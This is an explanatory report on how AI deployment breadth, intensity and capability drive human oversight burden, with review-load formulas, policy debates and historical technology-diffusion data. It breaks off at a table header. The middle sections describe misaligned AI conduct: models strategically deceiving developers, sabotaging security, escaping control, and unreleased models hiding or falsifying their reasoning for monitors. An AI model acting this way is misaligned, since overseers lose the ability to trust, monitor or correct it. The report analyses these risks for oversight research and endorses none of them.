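# Does wider deployment of AI create oversight work faster than better models do?

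## What are deployment breadth, capability and oversight burden?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that people and institutions do to catch AI systems' errors and prevent their misuse. This work may take more time each year because more people use AI or because each person gives it more to do. More capable models could add to the work by being more dangerous, or reduce it by needing less checking.

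Suppose an office of 200 people uses a single chatbot, and whoever asks it a question reads the answer before acting on it. A year later the office runs 400 agents, programs that sort incoming mail, reconcile invoices, book travel and amend customer records. The agents use the same model as the chatbot did, and it would score the same on any test as it did a year ago. But somebody now has to know what 400 programs are doing to the company's records, and reading every answer no longer works. If the supplier switches to a better model, the office might need fewer checkers, or it might just give the agents more to do.

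By August 2026, interactive agents at the AI company Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But Anthropic's models were improving over the same months, so we can't use its experience to separate the effect of more use from the effect of better models. To do that, we need to distinguish deployment breadth, capability and oversight burden.

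### Breadth, intensity and capability

*Deployment breadth* is the number and variety of people, organisations and tasks that use AI. *Intensity of use* is how much AI does in each case, counted in hours, actions or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). *Capability* is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a capability always holds "in specific conditions", so a test score describes a model with particular tools and a particular amount of time. The imaginary office increased its breadth (mail, invoices, travel) and its intensity (from a few answers to hundreds of actions a day), but capability did not change.

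Intensity depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's programming tool, Claude Code, reports that the more expertise a person brought to a session, the more work Claude did per instruction.

An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. In an example from Anthropic, a traveller asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt from a photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy, then carry on. As a chatbot without tools, the same model could read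 the receipts but couldn't file the claim.

A *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the part that runs the loop a "harness" and keeps "scaffold" for the tools and modules, but this report uses "scaffold" for both. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already noted that scaffolding can make a model more agentic, so an office can go from a chatbot to 400 agents without changing the model.

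The *developer*, which trains the model, and the *deployer*, which uses it in a product or an organisation, share responsibility for the result. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how the European Union's AI Act divides duties more finely, among model providers, system providers and deployers. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each of these knows. For example, the developer has the model's test scores but not the office's invoices.

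### The forms oversight takes

The most direct form of oversight is approval before an action. A user of Claude can let it read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic concedes that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval requests. Its programming tool therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start, which makes reviews fewer but longer.

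Monitoring happens while the system runs. People watch it, or software watches it and alerts them, and someone can stop the run. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to show that noticing a problem and ending it are separate steps, each with its own delay.

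An audit comes afterwards, when someone takes a sample of last month's invoices and compares what the agents did with what the policy required. Finally, there is regulation, in which a public authority sets duties and can punish those who ignore them. Most of the substantive duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, and an agent is not automatically high-risk. The EU has also postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For now, then, an office that uses an ordinary agent is left to do most of the checking itself.

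*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the office could not test the agents thoroughly once and then leave them alone. Agents are meant to work without anyone spelling out their steps, so nobody can list in advance all the sequences they might follow, and a review of finished outputs misses some of the errors. Current practice seems consistent with this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

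### Counting the work

The *oversight burden* is the human and institutional effort needed to keep the errors and misuse of deployed AI at an accepted level. For the part of it that consists of reviewing actions, a simple formula gives the total:

**B = N × a × r × t**

Here N is the number of deployments (breadth), a is the number of actions each one takes per day (intensity), r is the share of those actions that need a person's review, and t is the time one review takes. The formula is true by definition, like "distance equals speed times time", so no survey could refute it. Surveys can measure how the four terms change.

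Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, each taking 200 actions a day, for a total of 200,000 actions. If 5% need review, people must check 10,000 actions a day. At two minutes each, that takes about 333 hours, enough to fill the eight-hour days of about 42 reviewers.

Now let the deployments double and the actions per deployment triple. There are 1.2 million actions a day, and at the old review share the burden is 2,000 hours. To keep it at 333 the company can still afford only 10,000 reviews, so the share that needs one must fall from 5% to about 0.83%. Faster reviews would help as well: a share of 2.5% and a review time of 40 seconds gives the same total. In general, writing the new values with a prime, the burden stays level when

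**r′ × t′ = (r × t) × (N × a) / (N′ × a′)**

The product r × t is the average review time per action, counting the many actions that nobody reviews. In the example, it was six seconds and has to fall to one. It must shrink by the same factor as the total number of actions grows. If use grows by 10% a month, average review time has to fall by about 9% a month, and after a year it must be under a third of what it was.

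The formula has no variable for capability, which causes much of the disagreement. A more capable model can lower r by making fewer mistakes. It can also raise t, because longer and more difficult work takes longer to check, and raise N and a, because people find more uses for a better tool. So the formula alone can't show whether use or capability drives the burden, only which terms each would have to change.

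The quality of the model does not directly determine r either. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether kidney injury followed a scan. For each system, they looked for the rule that needed the least clinician review to bring the human and agent together to a set reliability. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the slightly better one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 cases per thousand. According to the paper, the amount of review depends on whether the wrong answers can be identified and sent to a person, which a single accuracy score does not measure. It also depends on the target, so a hospital that wanted 90% would have a different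 r with the same agents.

Averages also hide differences between deployments. Suppose the company with 1,000 deployments adds 100 more that handle payments. Each new deployment also takes 200 actions a day, and 30% of those actions need a five-minute review. The new deployments create 500 hours of work a day, more than all the others combined. Strictly, one should therefore calculate the burden for each kind of use and add up the results. Even for the same task, the burden can depend on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine and, after a first month of losses, tried again with improved models and better oversight tools. Results got much better in the company's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is one anecdote, but it shows how r can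 jump when a system is given to new users.

Computers routinely log deployments and actions, so N and a can at least be counted. The review terms are much less certain. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. The formula also omits work that arises per system or per firm rather than per action, such as setting permissions, investigating an accident or writing a regulation.

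### Burden, capacity and the harm left over

The burden is the checking effort needed, and *oversight capacity* is the checking effort that people and institutions can supply. If an office halves its review share because it is short of staff, it supplies half the effort but its burden stays the same. Whatever the missing reviews would have caught now gets through. This residual harm is a third quantity, which neither burden nor capacity measures.

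Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names oversight of agents' actions as one of three things the public should be able to track. Pistillo and colleagues work out from the company's disclosures that software flags roughly 100,000 of some 50 to 100 million transcripts of agent activity each week, and that people read about 50. If a proper reading took ten minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration, one person could read those 50 in about a working day, but reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 people working full time.

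The burden could be 50 readings or 100,000, depending on how many of the flags really need a person, which the disclosures don't report. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before anyone sees them. If these systems discard only false alarms, the burden is small and the capacity is adequate, but if they discard real problems, capacity falls far short. To find out, Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many both the software and the people miss. They know of no published test of this kind that covers the human reviewers.

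When reviewers can't keep up, the result can be delay rather than harm. Reid and colleagues recommend that an organisation set a maximum load per reviewer and, once the queue exceeds it, slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers. Something like this slowdown already happens unplanned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting on a human account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions. This waiting slows work but is fairly safe, though people are tempted to end it by approving things without careful review.

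Hours of review are only a rough measure of oversight capacity, because reviewers can put in the time and still miss defects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific failures.

### Harm per use times number of uses

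Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For everyday errors, the total harm is therefore the average harm per use that remains after all checks, multiplied by the number of uses. If one action in 50,000 ends in a wrong payment that nobody catches, a company with 200,000 actions a day will make four such payments daily. With 1.2 million actions a day it will make 24. To keep the total at four, a safer model or better checking would have to cut the rate to one in 300,000.

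This linear picture is a good first approximation, but it fails when agents share faults. Suppose each of the office's 400 agents has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the office sees about four a day and seldom more than ten, and it can staff for that. But the agents all run on one model. Suppose instead that every failure stems from a single flaw in that model, which some unusual input triggers one day in a hundred. Then all 400 agents fail together on that day, and none fail on the other 99. Reid and colleagues point out that a workforce of independently minded employees has no equivalent to this. The average is still four failures a day, but a review team sized for that average would be overwhelmed. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a burst of 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 readings a week, though they allow that reviewers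 could speed up in an emergency.

Multiplying the number of uses by a failure rate per use also does not work where agents act on one another's output, because a failure may not be attributable to any single agent or use. The ​calculation is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened and could perhaps happen only once, because there is no observed rate to multiply.

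## Does risk arise when a model is built or when it is used?

A model can cause harm only when someone runs it, but people disagree about what determines how much harm it then causes. The amount may depend on how many places use the model and how much authority they give it, in which case most oversight belongs with the offices, hospitals and banks that deploy AI. Or it may depend on the abilities the model had when its training ended, in which case the developer has to do some of the checking before anyone else uses the model.

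### From invention to everyday use

The best-known argument for concentrating on use is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society substantially but over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think people can stay in control of it throughout.

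They divide progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods that make models more capable, and innovation turns those methods into products. In the adoption stage, individuals and firms start using the products. In the diffusion stage, their use spreads across society, which may require companies to reorganise and legislators to change the law. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: the large language model, the AI code editor, people making simple apps for themselves, and "extreme personalization".

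Different things limit the speed of each stage. Computing power limits invention, as does researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. Innovation often depends on real-world experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. Diffusion is slower still because habits and organisations have to change; factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

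Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones somebody had already spotted. Higher benchmark scores would not have exposed this problem, which people found by using the tool.

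In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI. They worry less about how fast capability grows because many steps separate a better model from its effects on society, and each step gives somebody a chance to intervene. They add that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. The economic argument is that better models don't remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving *alignment*, which means making a model reliably act as its developers and users intend. Slow diffusion gives institutions time to build oversight capacity, but it isn't evidence that their checks will work on a very capable system.

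### Controls outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and humans then lose control of that power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step once a system is capable enough, so they focus on making the system well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to prevent the first step by withholding power from AI systems.

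They have a good reason for distrusting controls inside the model: it often lacks the context to judge a request. The same persuasive email could serve a marketing department or a fraudster, and it becomes harmful only when combined with other software and stolen addresses. Useful defences therefore act after the text leaves the model, through email filters, browser warnings and staff training. For AI that a firm deploys itself, they recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs, along with audits and monitoring. They see little value in having a person approve every action, because either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

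The essay relies mostly on self-interest to keep such controls in place, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and on regulation to fill the gaps. Its best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But the essay also discusses social media, where market pressure did not produce safe recommendation algorithms. It is easy to tell whose car hit somebody, but very hard to show which feed contributed to a teenager's depression. So the essay's optimism seems justified for harms that people can trace to a product, and much less so for other harms.

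*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, reduces their position to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people supervising AI even when it would be tempting to remove them. Their essay expects a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it, so a rising oversight burden would be part of the plan. But people could choose otherwise, and evidence about electricity or cars can't settle in advance what they will do. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence, rejects the prediction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the speed limits and the idea that control without alignment is enough.

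### Resilience or restriction

Focusing on how AI is used leads to a policy of *resilience*, which means preparing for harm in advance so that it does less damage. Examples are early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. The alternative, *nonproliferation*, limits who can get powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a market with few models would leave many applications exposed to the same flaw. They also admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared.

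In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts their economics but not their conclusions about safety. He calls their essay one of the best and wisest on AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He objects that AI models develop abilities their developers did not foresee, including ones useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

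Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted instead of demonstrated harm, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Such measures can be worthwhile, but they demand a great deal. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. In their view, restrictions on leading models gain a few months at most, and governments should use that time to build defences.

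The same essay concedes that the limits on how fast AI diffuses offer little protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to rewrite its procedures. Protection against misuse therefore depends almost entirely on resilience, which the essay concedes governments have neglected. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software firms to act together, whereas an executive order can restrict a few AI companies at once. The essay also expects schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences to be at real risk during the transition. A narrower version of Thompson's worry therefore remains, which is that resilience might be the better policy and still come too late.

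### Why a more capable model may be more dangerous

The opposing case starts with AI systems that work against their users. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect this danger to grow, only some of which concern capability itself.

One reason is that more capable models are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone noticing. A model that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down can more easily deceive its developers strategically. Redwood also expects future gains to come increasingly from training methods that make misalignment more likely, such as rewarding a model for results on very long tasks. This reason concerns how developers build a model and what it can do, regardless of how many people use it.

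People will also use better models more and trust them with more. Developers and deployers have limited what AI can access and checked its output largely because it wasn't good enough to be worth running without those limits and checks. As AI improves, Redwood expects them to run it autonomously, on a massive scale and with wide permissions, because that will be very productive. The danger here comes from deployment and from the authority people grant AI, though they grant it because the AI is more capable.

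The remaining reason is that undermining human control is difficult, so a more capable system is more likely to succeed. It might quietly sabotage a company's computer security while doing its assigned work, or escape the company's control and run unsupervised. Taking over the world would be much harder, even for a system that had already escaped. This risk depends mostly on capability, although sabotage from inside also requires access.

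The three reasons multiply. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, a 10% chance that its permissions then give it an opening for serious harm, and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. Together they make a risk of one in 1,000. If a better model doubles all three chances, the risk rises to eight in 1,000. To bring it back down through permissions alone, the deployer would have to cut the chance of an opening from 20% to 2.5%, a quarter of what it was with the old model. The deployer would thus have to grant much narrower permissions just when a better model makes broad ones more profitable.

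A Redwood researcher roughly estimates that AI that makes AI research three times as fast poses a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, if the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The estimate rises to 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for AI that fully automates the research. The researcher calls these estimates very uncertain. They also assume particular permissions and levels of use, so the hundredfold rise can't be attributed to capability alone. Redwood expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is large, because a hostile system would still need the skill and opportunity to do much damage.

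Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that AI earns authority in steps. A robot sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible would never be promoted to running a factory if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips. This reply works well for clumsy systems, but it is harder to apply to a system that behaves well in small jobs because it is being tested, and badly once it has real power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, arguing that AI also helps to detect it, that developers can examine a model's internals, and that there are further defences outside the model. Redwood's worry about unwritten reasoning is a reason to doubt that detection will keep pace. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether tests can reliably reveal how a system will act with more authority. The argument from use is strong even for very capable AI if they can, but otherwise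 a good record in minor jobs is little evidence of how a system will behave later.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

The stages of diffusion rest on the assumption that a model affects no one until it leaves its developer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. The sources say these models are difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and some insiders think the problem is fixable. But if the sources are right about the hidden reasoning, the case for letting AI earn authority by passing tests is weaker.

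Employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An adoption survey would miss those models because it counts the people and firms that use AI products. Yet a model may do a great deal of work inside a laboratory, close to the code and security systems that later models depend on. Deployment breadth is then close to zero while intensity is very high. Anthropic's agents already work more hours than its employees, which shows how far breadth and intensity can diverge.

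Internal use can also harm outsiders. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

These harms still literally come from use, because somebody was running the models. But the speed limits that reassure Narayanan and Kapoor hardly apply, since a laboratory can put a new model to work without finding customers, retraining a workforce or satisfying a hospital regulator. Their remedies, such as narrow permissions and automatic cut-offs, would still help, but only the laboratory can apply them. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that its authors are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement,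 with each model building a better successor. That would presumably happen inside a laboratory first. They answer that a model can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design, which is persuasive for drug trials but less so for cyberattacks.

### One disaster against many small errors

Even if nearly all incidents came from ordinary use, it might not need most of the oversight. The usual measure for comparing frequent and rare harms is *expected loss*, the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a chatbot with a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

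Suppose AI systems in one country make ten million small errors a year, each costing $10 to fix, for a total of $100 million. The country also faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion a year, ten times the cost of the small errors, although in almost every year the incident records would show only small errors.

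The value of oversight depends on which risk it reduces. A checking programme that prevents half of the small errors saves $50 million a year, while one that lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth saves $100 million in expectation. Counting errors would show whether the first programme worked, but ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't show whether the second had. Wider use also affects the two risks differently. If the country doubles its use of AI and nothing else changes, the small errors cost $200 million a year, but a catastrophe that depends on a single very capable model may be no more likely than before.

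Narayanan and Kapoor reject this sort of calculation for AI policy. They argue that the probabilities are only personal judgments, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model of one, and that experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a speculative risk in this sense. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative, because more observation wouldn't reveal whether a war is coming.

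Their objection to the 1-in-10,000 figure is fair, because the figure is invented, but it does less damage to the comparison itself. With the costs above, the two harms are equal when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, so a government only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below that, though it might be unable to do even that. But spending everything on the small errors would assume that the chance is lower, and the lack of data doesn't support that assumption either. The method does stop helping anyone choose if one assigns extinction an infinite cost, because any chance of it then outweighs everything else.

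### Harms that build up

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of catastrophic AI risk. The familiar kind is *decisive* risk, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Climate change is similar, since no single emission matters much.

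Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Society could cope with any one of these problems alone, but each makes the others worse. For example, people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response to unemployment.

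*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if each AI system does exactly what its owner wants, with no criminal misuse or sudden jump in capability. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, wages will no longer be people's main source of income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies with growing economic power can then influence politics and culture to speed up the change.

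Kulveit and colleagues expect a company that insists on strict human oversight to fall behind competitors that hand control to AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the careless competitors to suffer for their errors. Both could be right about different industries. Oversight is worth its cost to a firm that bears the losses from its own mistakes, as with a crashed car, but it is an optional expense when those losses fall on others.

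Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In both accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but people also organise, protest and change the rules. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think resistance would be difficult because the pressure on each institution spreads to the ones that might correct it.

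Narayanan and Kapoor say that their own concerns roughly match accumulative risk, although they think such harms are unlikely to be existential and attribute them more to people pursuing their own interests than to attackers. These harms grow with breadth of use, but reviewing more actions would not catch them. If every accounting firm in a city stopped hiring trainees because agents did the junior work, a reviewer could check every ledger and find no mistakes. Fifteen years later, the city would have few accountants experienced enough to review anything. Counting reviewed actions would not have revealed this loss of oversight capacity.

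### When a modest model is enough

Some harms require neither widespread adoption nor a leading model. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and measured how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored 52%, so the finding concerns fairly modest performance. Puri also warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests.

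In the other half of the study, Puri estimated how much computing harmful campaigns would take, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based their scale on real cases, such as a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum with about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. He broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computing needed to generate each kind with models of under 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and varied the assumptions at random to get a range. Nearly all the campaigns were feasible on consumer-grade hardware. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures took more computing than any of them, so a compute threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of research.

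The simulation shows that people could produce the material, but not that it would fool anyone. Puri concedes that models this small have not been fully proven capable of carrying out the campaigns. But he cites experiments suggesting that some of their output is good enough. Small language models changed political opinions more than a human control group did, and people recognised fake images and voices only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

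*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In another experiment that Puri cites, Claude 3.5 changed attitudes, beliefs and behaviour more effectively than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, since changing someone's behaviour isn't always against their interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that control becomes much easier if concern about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded, so it matters that the early evidence points the other way.

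Holding back the most capable models would therefore not be enough to prevent fraud and disinformation, because cheaper models may be good enough for both. Yet Puri's first result suggests that more capable models also add to the risk, after a delay. If the model size needed for a given performance keeps falling tenfold a year, home computers will soon run models as capable as those only a large laboratory can run today, and the defences have to be ready by then.

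### Which risks each argument covers

The argument that risk arises from use applies very well to everyday accidents such as wrong payments and misdiagnoses. These accidents require a deployed system and increase with use, and the deployer usually has both the information and the motive to prevent them. The argument also applies to much of the slow damage to jobs, trust and institutions, although the remedy there is more often to change who bears the losses than to check individual outputs. For fraud with modest models, it leads to the right defences, such as filters and secure systems, but slow adoption by firms is no reason to expect less fraud.

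Redwood's argument covers systems that deceive their overseers, sabotage work or escape control. It doesn't cover ordinary errors such as misread receipts, so a count of those errors is no evidence against it. The dangers it does cover also depend partly on how much authority people give a model, so deployers can reduce them, but the developer has to look for hidden misalignment before anyone grants that authority. If only the developer uses the model, no outside deployer provides a further check.

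## What do earlier general-purpose technologies show about spread and supervision?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, partly because electricity did. Economists have measured how fast electricity and dozens of other technologies spread, and there are also long records of deaths from cars and steam boilers. We can use these records to check how accidents, and the work of preventing them, changed as use multiplied.

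### What makes a technology general-purpose

A *general-purpose technology* spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its best-known form in 1995. In a passage quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), they call most such technologies "enabling" because the technologies open up opportunities, but users have to work out the solutions. Their most important property is *innovational complementarity*, which means that improving the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. For example, when chips improve, makers of electronic devices can build their own advances around them.

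Other economists later proposed four tests for a general-purpose technology: plenty of room for improvement, a broad range of uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Waterwheels, railways, lasers and the factory system have all passed. David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. AI would pass too, but complementarity is the test that matters for oversight, because if users invent most of the applications, the supplier can't list in advance everything that will need supervising.

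### Why factories waited for electricity

Paul David's 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer" used the slow gains from electric motors to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The delay came from the factory buildings as much as the motors. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often kept the shafts and belts and used each motor to turn a section of shafting that served several machines, an arrangement called "group drive".

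The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order the work required. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But an owner with a serviceable steam-era plant had little reason to tear it down, so many waited until the 1920s, when investment boomed and power from central stations had become much cheaper. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) places the whole shift from shafts to individual motors between 1880 and 1930.

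David and Wright report that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year, with improvement in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute this only partly to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

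Someone counting factories with electric motors in 1919 would therefore have missed much of the change still to come. Reorganisation also changed what employers needed from workers. Electrified plants were more vulnerable to disruption, so reliable, long-serving workers became more valuable, and unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, gave individual workers more discretion. If AI follows the same pattern, much of the oversight work will arrive when organisations rebuild their procedures around agents, which may be years after they first pay for a chatbot.

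### Measuring arrival and use separately

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. In a 2008 draft, they note that this acceleration began long before the digital revolution. They attribute 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries.

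Statistics often start years after a technology has arrived, so the economists infer its arrival from the shape of its growth. A simplified version of their equation is:

**y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)**

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. Because of the last term, use climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1940. By 1950 the first has had it for 40 years and the second for 10. Over the next decade, with β₃ set at 1 and the steady trend β₂ left out, use grows by a quarter in the first country (50/40) and doubles in the second (20/10). The economists infer the date of arrival from such differences in growth. Any gap in the level of use that remains after adjusting for arrival date and income appears in β₁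 and reflects how heavily each country uses the technology.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries narrowed over two centuries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Non-Western countries used the technologies about 47% as intensively as Western ones. In their model, differences in lags explain much of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the divergence during the twentieth.

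"Intensity" here combines the number of users in a country with the amount each one uses, so it is broader than in the formula for oversight burden. The same total use can require different amounts of supervision. A thousand offices whose agents take ten actions a day per office produce as many actions as ten offices whose agents take a thousand, but the thousand offices need a thousand sets of permissions and a thousand people who understand them.

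Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies. The average lag was 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. They also report that the gap in intensity has begun to close for technologies invented since 1990. That finding rests on three generations of mobile network, and the data for these count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. For the internet, they estimate that intensity in developing economies is only about 44% of the level in advanced ones. Digital technologies clearly arrive faster, but there is only weak evidence that countries then use them equally.

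### Road deaths as miles times risk

Road deaths equal the number of miles driven multiplied by the deaths per mile. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives all three quantities for the United States in every year from 1900 to 2024. A selection shows how differently they moved:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
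|---|---|---|---|
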